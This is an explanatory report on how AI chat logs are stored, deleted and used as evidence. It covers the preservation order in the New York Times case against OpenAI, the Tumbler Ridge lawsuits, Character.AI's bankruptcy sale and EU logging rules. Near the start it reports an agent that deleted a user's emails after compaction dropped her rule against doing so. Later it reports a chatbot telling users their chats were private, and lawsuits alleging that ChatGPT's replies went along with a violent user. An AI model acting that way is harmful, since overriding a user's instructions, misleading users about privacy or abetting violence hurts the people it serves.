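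There is a good case for holding the developers of the compaction software mainly responsible, since they can protect a rule with about 47 tokens, while most users don't know that the rule is at risk. A developer could fairly reply that no software can identify every important instruction, and that the user chose to give the agent the power to delete. But that reply is less convincing if the product compacts the history without telling the user. It is also weaker since Yue's case and Chen's experiments, which make it harder for developers to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

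### What an investigator would need

A complete transcript could mislead an investigator. It would show Yue's instruction followed by the deletions, as if the agent had read the rule and disobeyed it. To find out whether the agent could still see the rule, the investigator would need to know what the model could read when it made the deletions, which may be very different from the full history. The investigator could answer the main questions with the following records.

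| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The original instruction, with its time and location | Did the agent receive the rule, and was it somewhere that compaction could remove it? |
| Every summary, with its time | When did the rule disappear, and did the summary change the task? |
| The summarising prompt, the settings and the versions of both models | Whose choices made the loss more likely? |
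| The exact text supplied to the model before the first deletion | Was the rule in view when the agent acted? |
| Every command and its result | Which emails did the agent delete? |
| Each message telling it to stop, with the time it reached the model | Could the agent have obeyed? |

OpenClaw's current documentation suggests that an investigator could recover much of this. The full conversation stays on the user's disk, and the software saves each summary in the session transcript. OpenClaw describes this transcript as append-only, meaning the software adds new entries without rewriting old ones. If the version Yue used worked the same way, she could have tested her diagnosis by looking for her instruction in the saved summary.

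Other systems make this harder. Anthropic returns its summaries as text that developers can read and save, but for customers with a zero-retention agreement it doesn't store the data after sending the response, so the only copy is the one the customer keeps. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a company that saved every message and every compacted item could still be unable to read whether a rule had survived. The company could load the item into a new session and see whether the agent followed the rule, but a single run in which it did would be weak evidence, because agents that had lost the rule in Chen's tests still complied 62% of the time.

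## The court order that kept deleted ChatGPT conversations

From May to September 2025, when most people deleted a ChatGPT conversation, it disappeared from their account but OpenAI kept a copy. A federal court in New York had ordered the company to keep these conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case, although hardly any of the users were involved in it.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar suits. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who haven't paid for them. The second allegation made users' chats relevant evidence. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of chats but was deleting others because users had asked it to or had used temporary chats.

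Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervised discovery, the stage at which each side has to give the other relevant evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein heard objections to her rulings.

### What Judge Wang ordered

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep every conversation. She refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and whether any law prevented this. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers had suggested in a new letter that it was deleting a significant number of chats.

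On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even if a user had requested the deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the European right to erasure to avoid the order.

The order couldn't bring back chats that OpenAI had already purged. But OpenAI takes up to 30 days to purge a deleted chat, so it could still save some that users had deleted since mid-April.

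### Who was exempt

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the customers affected by the order: users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most businesses using the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organisations, or ChatGPT Edu, for universities.

The order also didn't affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI never logs their prompts or the model's answers, so it had nothing to preserve. The agreement protected them better than pressing "delete" protects a user, because deleted text has already been stored, and a court can order OpenAI to keep it before the deletion is complete. Most individual users couldn't get such an agreement.

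Zero retention protects a hospital's confidentiality, but it also removes evidence. If a website used a zero-retention service to rewrite Times articles, OpenAI would have no transcript. The publishers would have to get the evidence from the website, if it had kept any.

### The case for keeping deleted chats

Both sides accepted that nobody could read tens of billions of conversations, so they would have to study a sample. The publishers feared that the chats OpenAI kept would be unrepresentative. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, the sample would understate how often this happened.

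Wang had raised the same possibility in January. On May 16, she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider the order and repeated her example of a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. She did not decide whether the deleted chats were relevant or whether keeping them was proportionate, that is, whether their likely value justified the cost and intrusion. She also invited the parties to propose limits on the order, or a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

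The advantage of this approach is that a court can later let a company delete data that was preserved unnecessarily, but it can't recover data that the company has destroyed. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, sum up the lesson for businesses as "segregation beats destruction". But a court can't undo the harm if a thief steals the stored chats in the meantime, or if people stop asking ChatGPT about their health or marriage because they can't rely on deletion.

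### OpenAI's objections

On June 3, 2025, OpenAI asked Stein to cancel the order. It argued that the publishers had no evidence that ordinary users obtained articles through ChatGPT, let alone that they deleted the results to hide it. OpenAI said the publishers had to use absurd prompts to get their own examples, including a threat to murder a kitten unless the model completed an article word for word. It also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims.

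OpenAI argued that full compliance would be disproportionate because it would require months of engineering work and damage users' trust. It also complained that the Times didn't object to its deletion practices until ten months after OpenAI's lawyers had explained them in February 2024. The publishers dispute this, citing a January 2024 letter in which the Times told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output.

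OpenAI had a particularly good argument about the API. Developers can't delete individual API logs, because OpenAI removes all of them after 30 days under its standard policy, so nobody could hide evidence by deleting selected ones. Wang kept the order in place for the API anyway. A different reason for keeping the logs is that deleting all of them leaves no sample, biased or otherwise. But that wasn't the reason she had given for the order, and it would justify keeping the logs of almost any online service that someone sued.

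Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This doesn't mean he found that users did this, since a district judge reviewing this kind of ruling decides only whether it was clearly wrong or contrary to law.

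### The users who tried to intervene

At least two users asked to join the case and oppose the order. Wang rejected the first user's request because he had filed on behalf of his company, which needed a lawyer to file, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. The second, Aidan Hunt, said he had sometimes given ChatGPT highly sensitive personal and commercial information. According to *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*, he argued that users had not been warned that OpenAI was now keeping their deleted and anonymous chats, and he called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program".

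Wang rejected that description, and she seems right, because OpenAI was storing the chats separately for a lawsuit and no government agency was reading them. But this doesn't answer Hunt's stronger complaint, which was about notice. A user who deleted a chat on May 14 had no way of knowing that OpenAI would now keep it. Briefly's summary of the same report quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warning that the order and the precedent it set posed "genuine risks to user privacy."

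After both users were refused, only OpenAI was left to argue for users' privacy. Its interests overlapped with theirs, but it also stood to gain if evidence against it disappeared. In a letter about a later dispute in the case, the News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, described OpenAI's privacy concern as "simply a pretext". The concern could have been sincere even though it also served OpenAI's interests. Wang could have separated the users' interests from OpenAI's by asking an independent lawyer to argue the users' side.

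### Do people who delete chats have more to hide?

People delete chats out of embarrassment, for tidiness, or because they share a computer. A user fits Wang's example only if they get an article out of ChatGPT, think this might cause trouble, and expect deletion to help. Someone who sees nothing wrong with avoiding a paywall has no particular reason to delete the chat. But the publishers only needed infringing chats to be deleted more often than other chats, even if most people who deleted chats weren't infringers.

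OpenAI's 99.994% figure leaves at most 60 relevant chats per million. To see how much selective deletion would matter, suppose there are exactly 60, and that users delete 10% of all chats but 20% of the relevant ones. The real share of deleted chats is redacted in the publishers' public filings. Of every million chats, users would delete 100,000, including 12 relevant ones. The remaining 900,000 would include 48 relevant ones.

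The inference would then be correct, since a deleted chat would be more than twice as likely to be relevant as one that OpenAI kept. But 99.988% of the deleted chats would have nothing to do with the lawsuit. A sample of the kept chats would give a rate of 53 per million, about 11% below the true figure, which probably wouldn't change anyone's view of whether ChatGPT reproduces articles on a large scale. If users deleted 80% of the relevant chats, however, the sample would give only 13 per million, which would be seriously misleading. The argument for the order therefore depends on how much more often users deleted relevant chats than other chats, and neither judge had evidence of that when they ruled.

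#### The proposed test

On May 29 Wang told the parties to start sampling chats. OpenAI set out a procedure in a proposed order it sent to the Southern District of New York (2025). The company would take two random samples of 5 million entries each from chats that US users had between April 14 and May 14. One sample would come from all chats, and the other would exclude temporary and deleted ones. OpenAI would then count how many prompts in each sample mentioned the publishers' names, their web addresses or the word "paywall". The preservation order would end if the publishers didn't claim a material difference between the samples, or if they did and the court sided with OpenAI.

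This draft could easily have missed a real difference, because its first sample mixes the deleted chats with a much larger number of kept ones. Under the same assumptions, with users deleting 20% of the relevant chats, the first sample would contain about 300 relevant chats and the second about 267. A gap of 33 could arise by chance. Comparing 5 million deleted chats directly with 5 million kept ones would find about 600 relevant chats among the deleted and 267 among the kept, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

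OpenAI's proposed search was also odd because it covered only users' prompts, while the publishers were worried about articles in ChatGPT's answers. It would miss someone who pasted in the opening of an article and asked for the rest without naming the newspaper, and it would count any request for a recipe from the Times as a hit.

The publishers say OpenAI eventually ran a comparison, but the results are blacked out in the public copy of their filing, so the public still can't tell whether the theory behind the order was true.

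### Two chats deleted on June 1

Suppose a user in Ohio and a user in Germany, both with ordinary Plus accounts, each delete a ChatGPT conversation on June 1, 2025. Suppose also that OpenAI follows the order as written. Under its normal rule, OpenAI would permanently delete both chats by July 1.

| Date | The Ohio user's chat | The German user's chat |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2025 | Leaves the account, but OpenAI must keep a separate copy | The same |
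| July 1 | The normal deadline passes and the copy stays | The same, whatever European law requires |
| September 26 | OpenAI stops having to keep newly deleted chats, but must still keep this one | OpenAI no longer has to keep the copy |
| October 22 | OpenAI says the copy remains in locked storage | OpenAI confirms that the duty has ended, but gives no date for deletion |

Neither user would notice, because the chat disappears from the screen for good on June 1. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored copies, and only to meet legal obligations. ChatGPT couldn't use them to personalise its answers. Wang's order didn't mention the memories that ChatGPT makes from chats, so ChatGPT could keep using a saved memory that the user had overlooked, even though neither the user nor ChatGPT could read the stored transcript it came from.

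If the Ohio user had instead deleted the chat on October 1, OpenAI's normal rule would have applied, and the copy would have been due for deletion by the end of the month. Only people who deleted something during the few months affected by the order lost the protection they had been promised.

### How the order ended

The publishers and OpenAI agreed to end the blanket preservation duty, and Wang approved the agreement on October 9, 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty as of September 26, after 136 days, with two main exceptions.

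First, OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This exemption depended on where the request came from, not where the user lived. OpenAI would have had to keep the German user's chat if it had been written on holiday in New York, while an American's chat from a hotel in Berlin would have been exempt.

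The second exception covered accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers chose, such as bostontimes.org, newscrab.com and parler.com. OpenAI must keep preserving logs from these accounts, wherever the requests come from. Most of the domains belong to small news sites, so the publishers presumably suspected the sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite other people's articles. The publishers can also ask to add more domains.

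The parties did not change OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve evidence. Under US federal rules, a party to a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records even without a court order, and a court can penalise it for failing to do so.

### The fight over 20 million logs

OpenAI had to keep the deleted chats, but Wang had said in May that she wasn't interested in making it give them to the publishers. The next dispute was about conversations that users hadn't deleted.

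The publishers had first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued for 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that approach, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

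In a comparable case, music publishers had obtained 5 million prompts and answers from Anthropic. OpenAI replied in a letter of November 14, 2025 that Anthropic had volunteered them without filtering for relevance, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether a company must hand over everything.

OpenAI's offer would have exposed far fewer private conversations. But matches alone can't show how common such conversations are, and the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search. Wang also thought that conversations with no trace of the publishers' articles could matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without permission. For example, they might show what people mostly use ChatGPT for.

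Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang considered enough to protect users' privacy: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the evidence. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. According to the publishers, he found that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI and the company kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning fits chats that users left in their accounts, but it would apply much less well to chats that users had deleted and OpenAI kept only because of a court order.

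#### What the publishers received

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

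Removing a user's identity from a chat is hard because a description of their job, illness and divorce may identify them as well as their name would. Deleting all of those details can leave little to study. A company might redact heavily either to protect its users or to frustrate its opponents, so the number of redactions doesn't show which OpenAI was doing.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs that predate its filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

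### The request for sanctions

The publishers made a fuller request for penalties on July 9, 2026, accusing OpenAI of continuing to delete chats after Wang told it to stop (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample disappeared before OpenAI delivered it, and that the company replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The replacements make up about 9% of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10%.

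If the publishers are right, some chats that should have followed the path in the table were destroyed. OpenAI told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving text from consumer chats and the API, and Wang had earlier thanked it for starting. But in February 2026 she described an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". The date of each deletion would also matter, because the blanket order didn't cover deletions after September 26, although OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve evidence still did.

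The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to treat it as established that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. They also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. Granting these requests would make OpenAI bear the consequences of the missing evidence, since nobody can now say what the deleted chats contained. One of the rules the publishers rely on requires proof that OpenAI meant to deprive them of the evidence. Following a published privacy policy is weak proof of that intent, but deleting chats against a judge's order would be much stronger.

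OpenAI denies wrongdoing. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company replied that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case" and said it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. On November 2, 2026, Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* reported that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide some or all of the case without a trial. The publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

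### Could a narrower order have worked?

The court didn't need 136 days of deleted chats to find out whether they differed from the rest. OpenAI's draft test used one month of chats, ending the day after Wang's order. She could have preserved the deleted chats from that month, ordered a direct comparison with the kept ones, and let normal deletion resume for everything else. If the comparison had shown a large difference, she could have extended the preservation order. The publishers might have lost some evidence in the meantime, but a short gap would probably have mattered little among billions of chats.

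The blanket order was defensible for a few weeks, since Wang needed time to design a good test and conversations were being deleted every day, but it is much harder to defend for the whole summer. She asked for narrower proposals three days after issuing it, so she evidently saw the problem too.

But a one-month sample wouldn't have preserved every infringing chat, and the publishers also wanted the chats themselves as evidence. OpenAI could have compared each chat with the publishers' articles before deleting it, and kept only the matches. At 60 relevant chats per million, perfect matching would have kept about 60,000 from every billion. Real matching would keep some irrelevant chats and miss chats in which ChatGPT had paraphrased an article. Scanning chats that people wanted deleted would also intrude on their privacy, but less than storing all of them for months.

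The publishers asked for something close to this in January 2025. OpenAI replied that it didn't have the technology to identify conversations that referred to their content. The publishers now say this was false, because OpenAI had already built search tools for an internal effort called Project Giraffe and used them on tens of millions of chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI disputes their account, and much of the testimony about what the tools could do is redacted in the public filing. If the publishers are right, OpenAI turned down the option that would have best protected its users, then objected on their behalf to the blanket order that followed.

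## Stored chats as evidence in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The strongest argument for keeping chats is that people other than the user may need them as evidence. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are suing the company, and much of their evidence is in conversations that OpenAI stored.

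### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI told CBS News that its automated tools and human investigators had flagged Van Rootselaar's account, which it banned in June 2025. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Claims Journal (2026) summarises, but the company decided against it. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't discover this account until the police named her.

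Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The company later told Canadian lawmakers that under its updated rules it would have referred the attacker to the police in 2025. Altman apologised to the town in April.

The parents of one injured girl sued in British Columbia in March. Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April, and 30 more complaints followed on September 2 from people who had been at the school. The province filed its own suit there later that month. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the main allegation, that OpenAI's investigators judged the June conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but officials responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations had anything to do with the decision.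 No court has tested the allegations.

### What the logs can show that witnesses can't

Van Rootselaar can't testify, and asking ChatGPT today what it told her would only generate new text. OpenAI's reviewers could testify, but they read the messages more than a year ago, and the case is against the company that employed them. The stored conversations contain the exact words on both sides, so they would show whether ChatGPT's replies discouraged her, pointed her towards help or went along with her. They could also help OpenAI if the replies were better than the plaintiffs allege.

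The dates also let a court compare what the reviewers had in front of them in June with what they later say they saw, and check how soon after the ban the second account appeared. OpenAI would find it hard to defend the ban as an adequate response if she returned within days and raised the same subjects, and easier if she asked mostly harmless questions for months.

The stored chats can't show who decided not to call the police, so the plaintiffs also need the reviewers' notes, internal messages and any written recommendation. The chats also can't prove the province's claim that a call would have prevented the attack. The police had previously held Van Rootselaar under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, so they already knew something about her. OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear the cases, partly because many of the witnesses and records are there. That argument is reasonable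 on the question of prevention, since the evidence about policing and mental health treatment isn't on OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI controlled access to the chats before a court got involved. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused the government's request for them. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the victims' law firm, Edelson, tells families that they can access a loved one's chat logs. That may help the relatives of a user who has died, but not the relatives of people the user killed.

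### How long OpenAI keeps a banned account

OpenAI doesn't publish a fixed retention period, just as it doesn't for deleted chats that it keeps for security or legal reasons. According to a privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, the company keeps personal data "for as long as needed" for purposes that include resolving disputes and enforcing its policies.

OpenAI removes a user's phone number 30 days after the user deletes their account, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for a violation. It presumably keeps banned users' numbers longer to stop them from signing up again.

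The survival of the Tumbler Ridge logs doesn't show OpenAI's usual practice either. The 2025 preservation order in the New York Times case was in force when OpenAI banned the account, so the company would have had to keep the chats even if its own rules required deleting them.

If OpenAI had applied its 30-day limit for deleted chats to banned accounts, the first account's conversations would have disappeared by the end of July 2025, more than six months before the attack. A company has a duty to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable, so its own retention period only has to last until then, which in this case was about eight months. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged text would have been long enough. OpenAI's open-ended policy could also cover that gap, but it lets the company decide later that it no longer needs the data and gives outsiders no deadline to hold the company to.

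### Judge Corley's ruling

By the autumn the chats were under seal in the court's files, and OpenAI and Altman wanted them to stay sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

US courts generally presume that the public may read what parties file, so anyone who wants a document sealed has to give specific, compelling reasons. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't done so. She called its blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already reported many of the conversations. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them in the autumn, one quoting unnamed sources.

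OpenAI pointed to the Canadian police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for sealing and the province opposed it. OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this reference "vague" and noted that in more than a month nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. That last reason is weak because if Van Rootselaar had written about a classmate, the classmate wouldn't know their name was in a sealed log, so they would have no reason to object.

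#### The Stored Communications Act

OpenAI's third argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when email providers and similar companies may disclose the contents of users' messages. The Act has exceptions, such as consent from the sender or recipient, but none for an ordinary civil subpoena. People who want someone's emails for a lawsuit therefore usually have to get them from that person, not from the provider. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

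There are good reasons to doubt that the Act covers ChatGPT conversations. An email provider carries a message to someone else, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to software that OpenAI runs, which makes OpenAI look more like the recipient. The Act also covers companies that store or process customers' data, but only if they aren't authorised to look at the contents for other purposes. OpenAI reviews some chats for safety and may train models on them. However, many people use ChatGPT to store and work on private documents, which is close to what Congress meant to protect.

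Corley found only that OpenAI hadn't made its case, so another company could still succeed with a better argument. Either reading of the Act has a drawback. If it doesn't cover chatbots, it doesn't stop a company from voluntarily giving users' chats to others. If it does, people harmed by a chatbot's user might be unable to get the logs from the only company that has them.

#### What stays hidden

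OpenAI wanted to seal everything, while the plaintiffs asked for narrow redactions. Corley agreed to withhold conversations that contain operational advice about explosives or other weapons, and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about how to file them under seal. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that one of the central issues is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. As of December 6, the court is due to unseal the rest on December 8.

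This ruling is about publishing chats, which is different from storing them or giving them to a court. When a company stores a chat, a few employees may be able to read it, and the justification is that somebody might need it one day. Disclosure in a lawsuit also lets the judge and the opposing lawyers read it, but the lawyers have to show that it is relevant and usually have to keep it confidential. Publication lets anyone read it and can't be reversed. The plaintiffs could win without publication, but the public would then have to judge OpenAI's conduct from leaks and the parties' own accounts.

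Someone could therefore support keeping these chats for years and still oppose Corley's decision. Her decision concerned one user, who had died and whose conversations are the subject of the case. Her reasoning wouldn't justify publishing the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case, since almost all of those users have nothing to do with the dispute.

### Other people's chats in court

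When a company keeps chats that victims could use as evidence, other people may seek them too. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that the Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. These conversations generally don't have the legal protection that covers what people tell their lawyers, doctors or therapists.

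In one case, a teenager known as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to his social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a possible settlement. He settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. One of his lawyers said the chats hadn't affected the outcome. Even so, a teenager who knows this can happen has a reason to stop asking a chatbot for help or to drop a lawsuit.

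In a Florida case, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say it should have made a similar report in their case. Police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

OpenAI gave governments and police data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size. Police can often find the conversations by searching a phone, without going to the company. Shorter retention would do little to protect users who leave chats in their accounts, but it matters a lot to people who delete them and believe they are gone.

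### When the company goes bankrupt

Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and planned to sell its assets, which could include users' stored chats. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on such sales. The platform's 12 million monthly users, some of them children, typically spend two hours a day on it.

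Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, the court normally has to appoint an ombudsman before it can approve a sale that breaks that promise. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued its policy already permitted the transfer. The Justice Department's office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that it wouldn't share them without their explicit permission. Most people would take that as a promise without checking it against the policy.

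The judge didn't require an ombudsman on October 30, but the court has since ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general oppose a sale to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which is offering $10 million for the platform and nearly all its private user data. The data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, so the bid comes to less than 50 cents per account, even if the platform itself is valued at nothing.

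Deleting all the chats before the sale would protect users from the buyer, but it would also destroy the evidence for anyone with a claim over what the chatbot told them or their child. The court could have an independent custodian keep the chats relevant to such claims and let the company delete the rest. Somebody would have to pay for the custodian, though, and the creditors are already short of money.

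### Would it be enough to keep flagged accounts?

One compromise is to keep the chats of accounts flagged for danger and delete everyone else's on request. The table applies this rule to the Tumbler Ridge accounts and two imaginary users, on the assumption that normal deletion takes 30 days and would also apply to a banned account.

| Chats | Normal deletion for all | Keep flagged accounts | Keep everything |
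|---|---|---|---|
| First account, banned in June 2025 | Gone by the end of July | Kept | Kept |
| Second account, if the user left the chats alone | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Second account, if the user deleted the chats before January 11, 2026 | Gone by the attack | Gone by the attack | Kept |
| A stranger's deleted chat about asthma | Gone | Gone | Kept |
| A novelist's deleted chat, flagged by mistake | Gone | Kept | Kept |

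The compromise works well for the main allegation, because it would have saved the conversations that OpenAI's reviewers read in June. It is unreliable for the second account, because OpenAI didn't know the account belonged to the attacker. If she had deleted those chats a month before the attack, she would have destroyed the evidence of what ChatGPT told her after the ban.

Most users would gain a lot of privacy. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its software flags 90 of them along with one in every thousand other users. The company would keep about 100,000 accounts and could delete the other 99.9% normally. But nearly everyone in the retained group would be harmless, and their chats would be unusually sensitive, which could hurt them if the company is later hacked or sold. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but more people would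 then read private conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have already proposed a class action accusing OpenAI of letting outside firms read such conversations without consent.

A more serious problem is that the company would keep evidence only of the dangers it noticed. If a family claims that the software should have flagged a conversation, the policy would have let the company delete that conversation. A company might also flag fewer users, since each flag creates a record of what it knew. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the criteria for flagging and testing the software, though it would need some unflagged chats for the tests.

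Retention would also have to start when messages are flagged, whether or not a ban follows. In an earlier lawsuit, Edelson alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged a user's messages without any meaningful intervention. Keeping records only from banned accounts could lose the evidence in cases like that one.

KRDO reports that the Tumbler Ridge families want a court to order OpenAI to prevent users banned for discussing violence from opening new accounts. If this worked, it would close much of the gap left by the second account. But a determined person can get a new email address and phone number, so reliable enforcement might require all users to prove their identity. That would make every stored chat easier to trace to a person.

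A longer delay before deletion would be simpler. If OpenAI had kept all deleted chats for 90 days instead of 30, it would still have had anything Van Rootselaar deleted after November 12, 2025. But every other user's deleted chats could also have been subpoenaed or sold in a bankruptcy for two months longer.

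## European law asks for both logs and erasure

OpenAI has no fixed retention period for banned accounts, and no AI law required it to set one. Two European Union regulations leave companies less freedom. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some systems to log what they do and the companies responsible to keep those logs for at least six months. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, to delete it when they no longer need it, and often to erase it on request. A log of how an agent treated someone is usually personal data, so both regulations can apply to it.

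### Which systems have to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act sets a design requirement for high-risk systems, which must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes these logs must serve, which are to help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or has changed substantially, help its maker monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it supervise its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a recruitment tool, for example, doesn't have to log the full text of every CV.

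Articles 19 and 26(6) set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. They must keep logs "under their control" for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. An employer that runs a recruitment tool on its own servers will probably hold most of the logs, but the provider may hold them if the tool is an online service.

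Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on how capable its model is. The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices is also high-risk.

Most general chat falls outside Article 12's logging rule for high-risk systems. Someone who asks ChatGPT about running shoes or for help with a job application isn't using one. The Tumbler Ridge conversations were general chat too, so Article 12 wouldn't have required OpenAI to log them even if the case had arisen in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, but that rule doesn't require logs.

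The same model can still become part of a high-risk system. An employer that turns a general assistant into a tool for screening applicants can take on a provider's duties under Article 25. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people. A tool that ranks applicants would therefore have to keep logs.

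#### The dates

None of these logging duties apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act to postpone them, mainly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

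The GDPR already applies in full, but the duty to keep logs under Article 26(6) doesn't start until December 2027. Until then, an employer can't cite that article as a reason to refuse an erasure request.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private employer could buy a screening agent in 2027 and avoid the logging duty for as long as its design stayed the same. Few AI products go unchanged for long, but the rule gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor. It's also unclear how the rule applies to an agent that rewrites its own memory. After a year, the agent's code and model might be identical, but thousands of new notes could have changed how it ranks people. Those notes probably don't count as a design change, even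 though they could affect applicants as much as one.

### What the GDPR limits

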